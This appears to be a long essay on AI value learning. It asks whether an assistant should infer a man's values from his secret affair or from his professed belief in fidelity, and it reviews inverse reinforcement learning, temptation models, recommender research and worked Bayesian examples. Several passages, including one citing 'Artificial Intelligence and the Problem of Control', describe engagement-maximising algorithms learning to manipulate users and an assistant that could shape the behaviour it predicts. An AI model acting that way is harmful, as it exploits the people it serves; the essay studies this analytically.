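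People seem to be much less honest about what they have done. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at studies that could check each person's answer against the facts. In some studies of business tax evasion, benefit fraud and cheating, self-reports came to less than half the true figure. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a gap of a few percentage points can be a large share of the fraud. If 10% of people have committed benefit fraud and 4% admit it, the survey understates the rate by only 6 percentage points but misses 60% of the people who committed it.

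List experiments may not solve this problem. The *Atlas* found only two studies that checked their results against the facts about each person, one of the Ugandan firms and one of voters. In both, list experiments were less accurate than direct questions. Some people seem to have misunderstood the task or just given a number that sounded plausible.

They may work better for other subjects. In 2017, Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson reported an online study of about 2,500 Americans. When asked directly, 17% said they had had a sexual experience with someone of the same sex. The figure was 27% with a version of the list method. If that is right, more than a third of those with such experience hid it even in an anonymous survey, decades after acceptance had begun to grow.

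If people readily lie about breaking rules but are fairly honest about supporting them, many rule-breakers may sincerely believe in the rules they break. That fits both the lapse reading and the free rider, who wants everyone else to obey. But these studies mostly covered different people and subjects, so we cannot infer from them what tax evaders think about tax evasion.

A small gap between survey answers also does not mean that people are honest with their neighbours, because most anonymous surveys compare a fairly private answer with an even more private one. When Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Saudi men across the country, 82% supported women's work when asked directly, and the list method gave 80%. The men told the researchers what they thought, but many had apparently never told one another. Similarly, Martin might admit to a stranger online that he no longer believes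 in fidelity and still teach the class on Thursday.

### Whether a new norm creates new preferences

Lifting a norm may change what people want as well as what they are willing to show. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that if people hear anti-immigrant views more often, some may eventually adopt them. Such a change is unlikely to explain the Pittsburgh results, because participants made their choice soon after reading one fact about an election, and private giving stayed the same. The Saudi results are slightly less clear. Among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, the sign-up rate was about 22% for those who learned about the others' support and 11% for those who did not. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, these men may have changed their minds or cared more about their reputation than their own opinion.

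New preferences are harder to rule out when a norm changes over decades. In Gallup's 2024 figures, about 23% of the youngest generation of adults identified as LGBT, compared with 3% of those born between 1946 and 1964. The older group's share had barely changed since 2012. If acceptance only uncovered existing preferences, we might expect more older people to have come out. But some may have built lives they did not want to disrupt. Younger people may also use words such as "bisexual" for feelings their grandparents had but never named, or may explore feelings their grandparents suppressed.

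Suppose 6% of a town's residents secretly do something the town forbids, and 1% do it openly. If 7% do it openly after the town lifts the ban, all of them may have been doing it already. If 20% do so ten years later, at least 13% of residents are new to it. Some of these will have always wanted to do it but been afraid, while others will have started wanting to since the ban ended. We cannot tell from the totals how many belong to each group.

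But this uncertainty doesn't affect how we explain the original 6%. They broke the rule while it was in force, so its abolition cannot have created the desire they acted on, though they may have come to approve of what they did only after it was abolished.

Martin's desire for his colleague would also predate his church's change of policy. If his guilt disappeared within a month of the change, he may never have believed in fidelity, or he may have sincerely accepted the rule because he trusted his church's judgement about marriage, until the church withdrew it. We would learn more if his guilt remained. If he still thought the affair was wrong years after anyone would blame him for it, fear of other people could hardly explain it, although habit might.

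Some of the men who sought treatment before 1967 probably believed that their desires were sinful or a symptom of illness. They were failing to meet a standard they held at the time, so the lapse reading would have described their state of mind correctly. But it would have been a poor guide to how they would want to live once they stopped believing this. A friend who helped such a man resist his desires would have been helping him follow his own values, but the man held those values partly because doctors and priests had told him he was sick or wicked.

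## What can be inferred from hidden and avowed behaviour together

A value learner will rarely see what Martin does after his church changes its doctrine. It will usually have to rely on what he did and said under pressure, such as his letter to the paper, his Thursday classes and, with luck, the messages on the second phone. Even if it had all of this and could predict exactly what he would do or say in any situation, it would not know what he values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that it would also need to be given assumptions that no observation of him could supply.

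### One affair, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by his values, or reward function R, and his planner p. No one can observe either directly. Together, the planner and reward function produce his policy π, which specifies what he would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Martin sees his colleague when his wife is away and stays faithful when she is in town. At least three explanations fit this small part of his policy.

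| How he plans | How he ranks the outcomes, best first |
|---|---|
| Rationally | Secret affair, fidelity, discovered affair |
| Giving way to whatever is close at hand | Fidelity, secret affair, discovered affair |
| Against his own goals | Discovered affair, fidelity, secret affair |

The first row is the hidden-preference reading and the second is the lapse reading. In the third, Martin most wants his wife to catch him, but he always picks the available outcome he likes least, which is a secret affair when she is away and fidelity when she is in town. This third reading is absurd, but it fits his conduct as well as the other two do.

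For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One possible planner produces Martin's policy whatever he values, so his conduct is compatible with his caring most about fidelity, the affair or stamp collecting.

Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the argument starts from a learner who already knows his whole policy. His avowals don't solve the problem either, because that policy includes what he would write to a newspaper, how he would vote in a secret ballot and what he would pay to avoid temptation. Someone still has to assume how his words and payments relate to his values.

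### What simplicity cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule that we should choose the simplest explanation, fails in two ways. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it.

First, it can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. The present-biased Martin gets 10 from an evening with his colleague, loses 15 the next day, and halves whatever comes later. Suppose we reverse both his values and his planner, so that the evening is worth −10 at the time and +15 the next day, and he always chooses the option with the lowest value. When the evening arrives, it is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, which is lower than the 0 he would get at home, so he goes. The day before, it is worth −5 + 7.5 = +2.5, so he tries to prevent it. This reversed Martin dislikes his colleague's company, yet he behaves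 exactly like the original, including volunteering for a late shift to avoid her. A program that describes him is the original's program with little more than two minus signs added.

Second, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that Martin values doing exactly what he does in each situation, or that he values nothing and just behaves that way. Once a program contains a description of his conduct, either explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A sensible explanation adds much more, because it has to specify how strong his biases are and when they affect him. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. Knowing that this bias exists doesn't tell us why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

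So a learner that preferred simple explanations might conclude that Martin values whatever he does, which is the problem Ostapiuk found with revealed preference.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that made the sensible explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, and they argue only informally that sensible explanations are complex. But the problem of the reversed Martin doesn't depend on those arguments, and it is serious by itself, because a system that got his values backwards would help him towards what he most wants to avoid.

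### Assumptions that help

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A poker example shows how much we rely on assumptions about how people pursue their goals. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. We could distinguish them if we could inspect her reasoning, or if we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards. But even then we would be assuming that she doesn't play to defeat her own purposes.

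Two modest assumptions would help in Martin's case. One is that people seldom work directly against their own goals, which rules out the reversed Martin. The other is that temptation can grow as an opportunity gets closer. This allows for a lapse without assuming that one occurred, so the learner can look for evidence such as a payment to prevent the evening.

Other assumptions would settle the dispute before anyone looked at the evidence. A learner can never conclude that Martin lapsed if it assumes he is fully rational, or that he is pretending if it assumes he means everything he says in church.

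We can also assume that a person's values fit together. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him near one, because we know he values his health. He proposes that a learner calculate how much a person values an outcome by adding how much they value it for its own sake to the difference it makes to other things they value.

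Suppose keeping his marriage is worth 100 to Martin, and the affair reduces the chance that it survives from 95% to 75%. Fidelity is then worth 20 to him as a way of staying married. If he would give up something for fidelity even when his wife could never find out, he also values it for its own sake. An ordinary utility function would contain only the sum of these two values. But this method works best when a person's values are well organised, and Martin's may not be.

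### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Even a learner with sensible assumptions will get some details wrong. Suppose Martin is having an affair and goes to his colleague whenever he expects more than 7.5 units of pleasure from the evening. If he multiplies later harm by 0.5 when deciding, the harm must be 15 units, so an evening that brings him 10 units of pleasure leaves him worse off by 5. A learner that assumed he multiplies it by 0.8 would still predict his behaviour perfectly, but it would estimate the harm at about 9.4 units and wrongly classify the same evening as leaving him slightly better off.

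Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove more general results of this kind. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that the two are largely unrelated. Many standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. If a learner gets that rate wrong, even by a tiny amount, or is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5. By contrast, one common model still gives the right ranking if the learner misjudges how randomly a person chooses.

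These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every conceivable set of values, but they do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid some of the problem by considering a restricted set of values or by combining behaviour with other data. They leave open whether their result about discount rates also applies to people whose preferences reverse over time, as Martin's do.

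*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, considers such people and identifies a different difficulty. In its example, a woman joins a gym because exercising seems worthwhile in advance, but once she is a member she prefers to go home.

It is unclear which of her two rankings should define the best plan. Skalse and Abate also prove that when people discount in this way, a learner generally can't identify the best course of action from their behaviour, even if it knows exactly how they discount. So a learner could be right about Martin's present bias and still not know enough about his values to advise him.

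### Modelling temptation

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the assumed planner more realistic, adding detail by hand or learning the planner from data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) took the first approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They were concerned about people such as a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A model might predict his smoking accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

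Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of present-biased people. Naive people think they will stick to their plans, while sophisticated people know that they won't. In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer to have lunch at a vegetarian café but find doughnuts tempting up close. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

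Evans and colleagues wrote a program that inferred a person's preferences, biases and beliefs from such routes. If Alice had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. Her route suggests that she either chose somewhat at random or was naive and preferred the café, though not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth's detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop was closed, she may have been heading there in the belief that it was open.

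In another test, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. If it had not allowed for present bias, it would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the detour to random error.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that someone liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. Another 71 people, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so opinion may be evenly divided.

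The same reasoning could help with Martin. If he takes the short way home past his colleague's flat, intends to walk on but keeps ending up inside, he resembles Alice. If he walks an extra mile to avoid her street, he resembles Beth, although he may only be afraid that a neighbour will see him. But human judgements are a weaker standard for an affair than for lunch, because few people have moral objections to doughnuts, while their opinions about affairs could influence what they think Martin values.

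### Two systems

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) models temptation as a conflict between a fast, automatic part of the mind (system 1) and a slower, deliberate part (system 2). For example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the doughnut at −1 and the kale at 1. Choosing the kale also takes self-control, which carries a penalty of ψ.

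For a snack now, kale is worth 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is less than 2. System 1 discounts a snack for tomorrow more than system 2 does. With the discount factors in Peysakhovich's simulations, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter chooses kale for tomorrow if ψ is less than 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

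Peysakhovich simulated dieters like this walking around a grid that contained both snacks, then tried to infer their values from their routes. A learner that assumed the dieters were rational inferred that they liked doughnuts, because they ate one whenever they started nearby, and it might then have offered them more. Learners with the correct model inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts. Of two learners given a slightly wrong version of the two-system model, only one still ranked the snacks correctly.

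He assumes that system 2's values are the person's true values, a normative assumption that his simulations can't test. It would also mislead us about Huckleberry Finn, who deliberately judged that he should turn Jim in. And it doesn't always support the lapse reading. If Martin plans the affair calmly and his guilt comes over him suddenly on the drive home, a two-system model might treat the affair as his real goal and the guilt as the impulse.

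Errors can make a person's values easier to infer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) credits Chan and colleagues with showing in 2021 that irrationality, if modelled correctly, can help a learner. For example, if a rational man goes to his colleague for 10 units of pleasure, we learn only that the later cost is below 10. If we know that a man halves later costs when he acts, and he plans to stay at home but then goes, we learn that the cost is between 10 and 20.

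### Treating statements as choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a way for the learner to use what people say as well as what they do. They treat every act, including speaking or switching off a robot, as a choice from a set of options, some of which may be unstated. The more a person values an option's result, the more likely he is to choose it. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the value of the result and β measures how reliably he picks the better option.

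Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about which options a person had. If it assumed that Martin could just as easily have told his class that fidelity doesn't matter, it would overlook the kind of pressure Kuran describes and treat his talks as stronger evidence of his values than they are. The learner therefore needs information about the consequences Martin would have faced for each statement.

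*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) builds on this approach for AI systems trained on people's choices between possible outputs. It proposes using a lower β for choices that a bias has probably distorted, so that those choices count for less.

Suppose Martin prefers either the affair or fidelity by one unit. With β at 1, he is about 2.7 times as likely to spend an evening with his colleague if he prefers the affair. With β at 0.2, he is only about 1.2 times as likely. If a learner used the lower β for tempting evenings, one of them would be only weak evidence that he prefers the affair. But 30 would raise the ratio to about 400 to 1, and the learner would conclude with near certainty that he does. Reducing β works for random errors, which tend to cancel out. But temptation pushes Martin in the same direction every time, so the learner has to model it directly,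 as Evans and colleagues did.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates flaws in decision-making together with preferences, so uncertainty about one carries over to the other. However, the decision-makers are language models playing games, and people may be harder to model.

Other new work still makes no allowance for lapses. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use simulated firefighters and drivers to infer how much weight an agent gives to each of several values. They assume that values are the main guide to behaviour. Under that assumption, a learner would take Martin's affair as a sign that he gives fidelity little weight.

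### When watching is not enough

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an observer can detect bias from a person's choices alone. In the paper's setup, the person repeatedly picks from several options and learns from whether each choice turns out well. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose 40% of Martin's evenings with his colleague go well, but he remembers half of the bad ones as good. To him, 40% + (0.5 × 60%) = 70% of them seem to have gone well. He will then choose exactly as an unbiased man would if 70% of his evenings went well. Biechy and colleagues prove that when the distortion is constant like this, an observer who sees only the choices learns nothing about which of the two men he is watching, even after a thousand evenings.

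The observer may learn more by intervening if the bias depends on what the person already believes. Someone with a strong confirmation bias explains away bad results when he is confident that he chose well. If the observer makes an option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up and the biased one will keep choosing it. This test can fail if the bias is fixed, whatever the person believes. For example, a man who overlooks some good results but always notices bad ones will respond to the failures just as an unbiased man would.

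Biechy and colleagues tested their theory with simulations and a small language model. The theory concerns mistaken beliefs about how things turned out, so it fits Martin better if he misremembers his evenings than if he knows they are bad for him and goes anyway. To use their test on him, someone would have to ruin several of his evenings. Offering him a private way to cancel them would be much less intrusive.

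### An illustrative calculation

Once we have chosen some assumptions, we can use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence and work out how much to change our minds. Suppose the affair is either a lapse or something Martin endorses, and that these are equally likely. The table shows invented probabilities for each piece of evidence. Each of the last two rows adds one fact to the concealment and remorse above it.

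| Evidence | Probability if a lapse | Probability if he endorses it | Resulting chance of a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hid the affair | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| He also showed remorse after his wife found out | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Added: before she found out, he paid in private to prevent meetings | 0.30 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Added instead: he planned the affair long in advance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 30% |

For the third row, we multiply the probabilities in each column, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.243 for a lapse and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0315 for endorsement. Dividing 0.243 by the sum of the two gives a chance of a lapse of about 89%. If he had both paid and planned, that chance would be 72%.

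The concealment makes no difference. The private payment counts for much more than the remorse, just as Martin's turning down the promotion counts for much more than his apology.

These figures depend on our starting point. If we had started by assuming that only 20% of affairs like Martin's were lapses, the concealment, remorse and payment would have raised the chance of a lapse to 66%. The figures also depend on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. We set the last probability in the third row at 0.05 because we assumed that people seldom pay to prevent what they endorse. If many men who endorsed their affairs also paid because they were afraid of being caught, that number should be higher. At 0.15, the chance of a lapse would fall from 89% to 72%.

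Multiplying the probabilities also assumes the clues are independent within each group. Among men who lapsed, for example, those who paid must be no more likely to show remorse than those who didn't. This is probably false, because a man who cares enough to pay is also likely to be sorry. If everyone who pays also shows remorse, whichever group he is in, then his remorse adds no information once we know he paid, and the chance of a lapse is 86%.

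The error is small there, but it can be large when many clues have the same cause. If Martin apologises to his wife ten times and a learner treats each apology as a separate clue of the same strength as his remorse, it will estimate the chance of a lapse at about 93%. But whatever made him apologise the first time, whether guilt or fear of divorce, probably made him apologise again. Thirty evenings with his colleague are not independent clues either, since each may make the next easier.

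The calculation also leaves out other possibilities. Martin may be divided, with no overall ranking, or he may have endorsed the affair at first and come to regret it. A learner that considers only two explanations will divide all its confidence between them, even if both are wrong.

### Conduct that nobody recorded

Martin's calculation starts with a discovered affair. Most secret rule-breaking is never recorded, so a learner also has to estimate what it is missing.

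Suppose that 2 people in a group of 100 are known to have had affairs, and that 5% of affairs come to light. The best simple estimate is that 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 people have had one. Someone with no known affair would then still have a 39% chance of having had one, so we would learn almost nothing from their clean record. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only two known cases. Even if all 100 people had had affairs, there would be about a 12% chance that two or fewer would come to light.

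We also can't assume that the known cases are typical. Suppose 20 of the 40 people lapsed and were careless, and each had a 9% chance of being discovered. The other 20 endorsed their affairs and planned carefully, so each had only a 1% chance. On average, we would know of 1.8 people who had lapsed and 0.2 who hadn't. The overall detection rate is still 5%, so the estimate of 40 would be right. But a learner that studied only the known cases would conclude that 90% of affairs were lapses, when the true figure is 50%.

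Real sources often have biases like this, though not always in the same direction. Prosecutors may concentrate on large, organised frauds and ignore someone who failed to declare one payment. A leak from a Swiss bank reveals people who went to the trouble of opening a Swiss account. In both cases, planners would be overrepresented. To correct for this, a learner would need separate detection rates for impulsive and planned offences. Anonymous surveys and random audits might help estimate these rates, but people lie in surveys and auditors miss things.

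Records also leave out private restraint, such as the evenings when Martin thought about phoning his colleague and went to bed instead. In the table, the strongest evidence of a lapse was a payment he made in private, which a learner would be unlikely to see. If only one in ten of these payments came to light, and discovery was equally likely for both groups, a discovered payment would be as informative as before. But finding no payment would lower the chance of a lapse only slightly, from 56.3% to 55.6%.

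## How much weight a value learner should give to each

Suppose Martin has an AI assistant that reads his messages and acts for him. When his colleague writes that she is free that evening, the assistant could book their usual hotel, or it could hold her message until morning and suggest dinner with his wife.

If the assistant relies on hidden behaviour, it will book the hotel, because that is what Martin has wanted on other Tuesdays. If it relies on what he says he values, it will hold the message back, because he teaches couples that fidelity comes before everything else. It could also ask him, or it could combine both kinds of evidence, estimate how likely he is to value each thing, and hold off when it isn't sure.

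### Trusting what people do

The best argument for trusting behaviour is that people are often better at choosing than at explaining what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with 267 American adults and the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the model received only a participant's choices, and another received only the instructions. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose from 13 new pairs of lotteries.

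The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy that saw the instructions 71%, and a copy that knew nothing about the participant 65%. Even two past choices could be as useful as the instructions, provided the choices weren't too easy. Many participants seem to have written poor instructions, since the model did about as well with instructions it had written itself from their choices (73%) as with the choices. Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of participants and less accurate ones for 28%.

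An advantage of three percentage points is small, and these participants had no reason to lie about lotteries. Ellis and Huang also judged both methods by behaviour, counting a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant later chose. That makes sense for lotteries, but it wouldn't help with Martin. The messages on his second phone would predict what he does next Tuesday better than his letter to the paper would, but he would also often go if the lapse reading were correct. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or social desirability makes their choices differ from their statements.

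AI researchers often ignore this difficulty. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences inferred from behaviour mix people's values with their addictions, impulses and responses to social pressure. For example, someone who puts work before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others.

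### The host with the potato chips

The typical failure of a value learner that trusts behaviour is to serve people's temptations. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Online platforms can make the same mistake even if they only want their users to be happy, because they can see how long people stay but not whether they are glad they did.

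In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and only the reflective self's benefit counts. The user looks at a series of posts. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth v to it on average, but also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, it stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, it wants to leave, but after each post there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

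benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self then wants to see five posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that the impulsive self continues (p) | Average posts viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
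| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last eight posts and leave the reflective self worse off by 0.5, so the user stops visiting. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse. It could also have raised the average from five posts to six by keeping the reflective self interested for longer, which would have raised the benefit to 3. A platform that records only how long people stay can't tell which of these it has done.

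An assistant that judged its success by how often Martin saw his colleague could make the same mistake. It might make their meetings so easy to arrange that he saw her seven evenings a month instead of three, and then deleted her number. But Kleinberg and colleagues, like Peysakhovich, assume that the reflective side has the person's real preferences, so we can't use their model to show that the affair is a lapse. Martin also had to plan, while the impulsive self in their model only reacts to the post in front of it.

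A learner may also change the behaviour it is learning from. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, algorithms that select content to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. An assistant rewarded for predicting Martin's evenings would do better if he saw his colleague every Tuesday.

### Trusting what people say

The best argument for trusting what people say they value is that they can disown what they do, and saying so may be their only way to tell us. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 users rated the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected by predicting what they would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts they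 followed.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set. Its selections were also angrier and more hostile to users' political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new top ten contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets came from opponents. Users may have been stating a bias that they would defend on reflection. This result is tentative because each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm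 had selected about half of them.

These users gave their ratings in an online survey, so they had less reason to pretend than Martin has at church. When people speak under pressure, a learner that trusts them risks enforcing a norm they privately reject. If it had taken gay men at their word in 1960, it might have helped some of them suppress desires they later acted on happily. If Martin stopped believing in fidelity two years ago, an assistant that hides his messages because of his Thursday classes serves his church instead of him. The church could make the assistant stricter by punishing dissent more harshly, since members would then profess its rules more often.

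### Extrapolated volition

A learner might avoid this problem by relying on what people would endorse after reflection instead of what they profess now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed an idealised version of this as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

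Suppose a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If it is in box B, giving him box B respects his volition better than doing as he asks. Extrapolation could likewise correct either Martin's conduct or the values he professes. If he would still want to be faithful once he understood all the consequences of the affair, the affair is a lapse. If he professes fidelity only because he has false beliefs about what will happen to adulterers, the extrapolated Martin might stop professing it.

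However, the result may depend on which change comes first. Huckleberry Finn thinks a better person would report Jim. If we first made him more like that person, he would lose his sympathy for Jim and might never question slavery. If he first learned more about slavery, he might no longer want to be that person. Someone would also have to decide how much more the extrapolated person should know, and Špecián's objection that any cut-off would be arbitrary applies here too.

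Yudkowsky's proposal gives a reason to care what Martin would think after reflection, but nobody can currently carry out that extrapolation, so a learner would have to guess the result. The learner's builders might then attribute their own morality to the extrapolated Martin, as many participants in Newman, De Freitas and Knobe's experiments seem to have done with other people's true selves.

### Inferring both together

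A learner that uses both behaviour and statements can look for a pattern in how they differ. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) designed a system that does this for films and videos. They give each item an "enrichment" value (how much the user benefits from watching it) and a "temptation" value (its immediate appeal). Both values affect choices and later ratings, but the researchers assume that enrichment affects ratings more than it affects choices, because people usually reflect more when they rate something. The system can therefore estimate both values from the differences between choices and ratings.

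Suppose Martin gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when he chooses how to spend an evening, and the reverse when he rates the evening later. Suppose also that the assistant can estimate the resulting scores.

| | Score when choosing | Score when rating | Enrichment | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening at home | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Evening with colleague | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 8 |

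For the evening at home, the choice score is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, and the rating is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. The assistant concludes that Martin benefits more from staying at home.

But perhaps Martin gives the ratings that his church would like to hear, so that enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in his ratings and 0.75 in his choices. The same scores would mean that the evening with his colleague has an enrichment of 8 and the evening at home 2. The assumption that ratings are more reflective therefore favours the lapse reading. That assumption is reasonable for ratings of a film that someone watched alone, but less so for anything Martin says where his church might hear. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the learner can't infer such assumptions by observing him, so even a learner that combines all the evidence can be confidently wrong.

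Anwar and colleagues also point out that people may ignore a recommendation that would be good for them. One of the three ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. Their system therefore considers what the user would do instead. To keep someone from gambling online, it might suggest the popular science show *MythBusters* rather than a video about how language models work, which he would probably skip. If Martin did want help staying away from his colleague, a night out with friends might work better than a sermon.

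In simulations, this system gave users more enrichment than systems that relied only on clicks or only on ratings. But Anwar and colleagues simulated the users' choices even in tests that started from real film ratings, so we don't know whether the system would help real people.

None of these studies concerned secret wrongdoing. The film viewers and Twitter users weren't hiding an offence or deceiving a spouse, and they could say what they liked without much risk. The studies give us reason to expect that behaviour and statements can diverge, and that a learner using only one of them may not notice. But we can't tell from them how large the gap would be for Martin, or whether to believe his behaviour or his statements.

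AI models already differ in how they treat such conflicts. Ellis and Huang gave models both a participant's choices and the written instructions. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think this may come from differences in how the companies trained them. Two assistants with the same evidence about Martin might therefore treat him differently without anyone deciding they should.

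### What Martin's answer is worth

Suppose Martin's wife has found out, he has told her he is sorry, and his colleague is still writing to him. In the earlier calculation, concealment and remorse gave a 56% chance that the affair was a lapse. The assistant can help him end the affair or help him continue it. Helping him continue a lapse counts as a loss of 1 unit, and so does thwarting a real preference.

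If the assistant helps him end the affair, it has a 44% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 0.44. If it helps him continue, its expected loss is 0.56. Helping him end the affair is therefore slightly better. Helping him continue would be better if thwarting a real preference were more than about 1.27 times as bad as serving a lapse.

The assistant might try to give each reading its due by helping him end the affair on 56% of evenings and continue it on the other 44%. But its expected loss would then be

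0.56 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.49,

which is worse than the best guess. Behaviour and avowals should both affect what the assistant believes, but that doesn't mean it should divide its help between them.

Asking Martin could help because he may know things the assistant doesn't. A fully reliable answer would remove the whole expected loss, so it would be worth up to 0.44. But his actual answer would be another avowal. Suppose the assistant asks whether he would like help ending the affair. If the affair is a lapse, there is a 90% chance he says yes. If he endorses it, there is still a 60% chance he says yes, because he is afraid his wife will see the answer. Multiplying these by the 56% chance that the affair is a lapse and the 44% chance that he endorses it gives the following probabilities.

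| | Lapse | He endorses the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 0.504 | 0.264 |
| Says no | 0.056 | 0.176 |

If the assistant does as Martin says, it will be wrong with probability 0.264 + 0.056 = 0.32. Asking him has reduced the expected loss by 0.12, about a quarter of the reduction a reliable answer would give. If Martin trusted the assistant to keep his answer private, so that he had only a 10% chance of saying yes when he endorsed the affair, asking would reduce the expected loss by 0.34. If that chance were 90%, the assistant would learn nothing from his answer.

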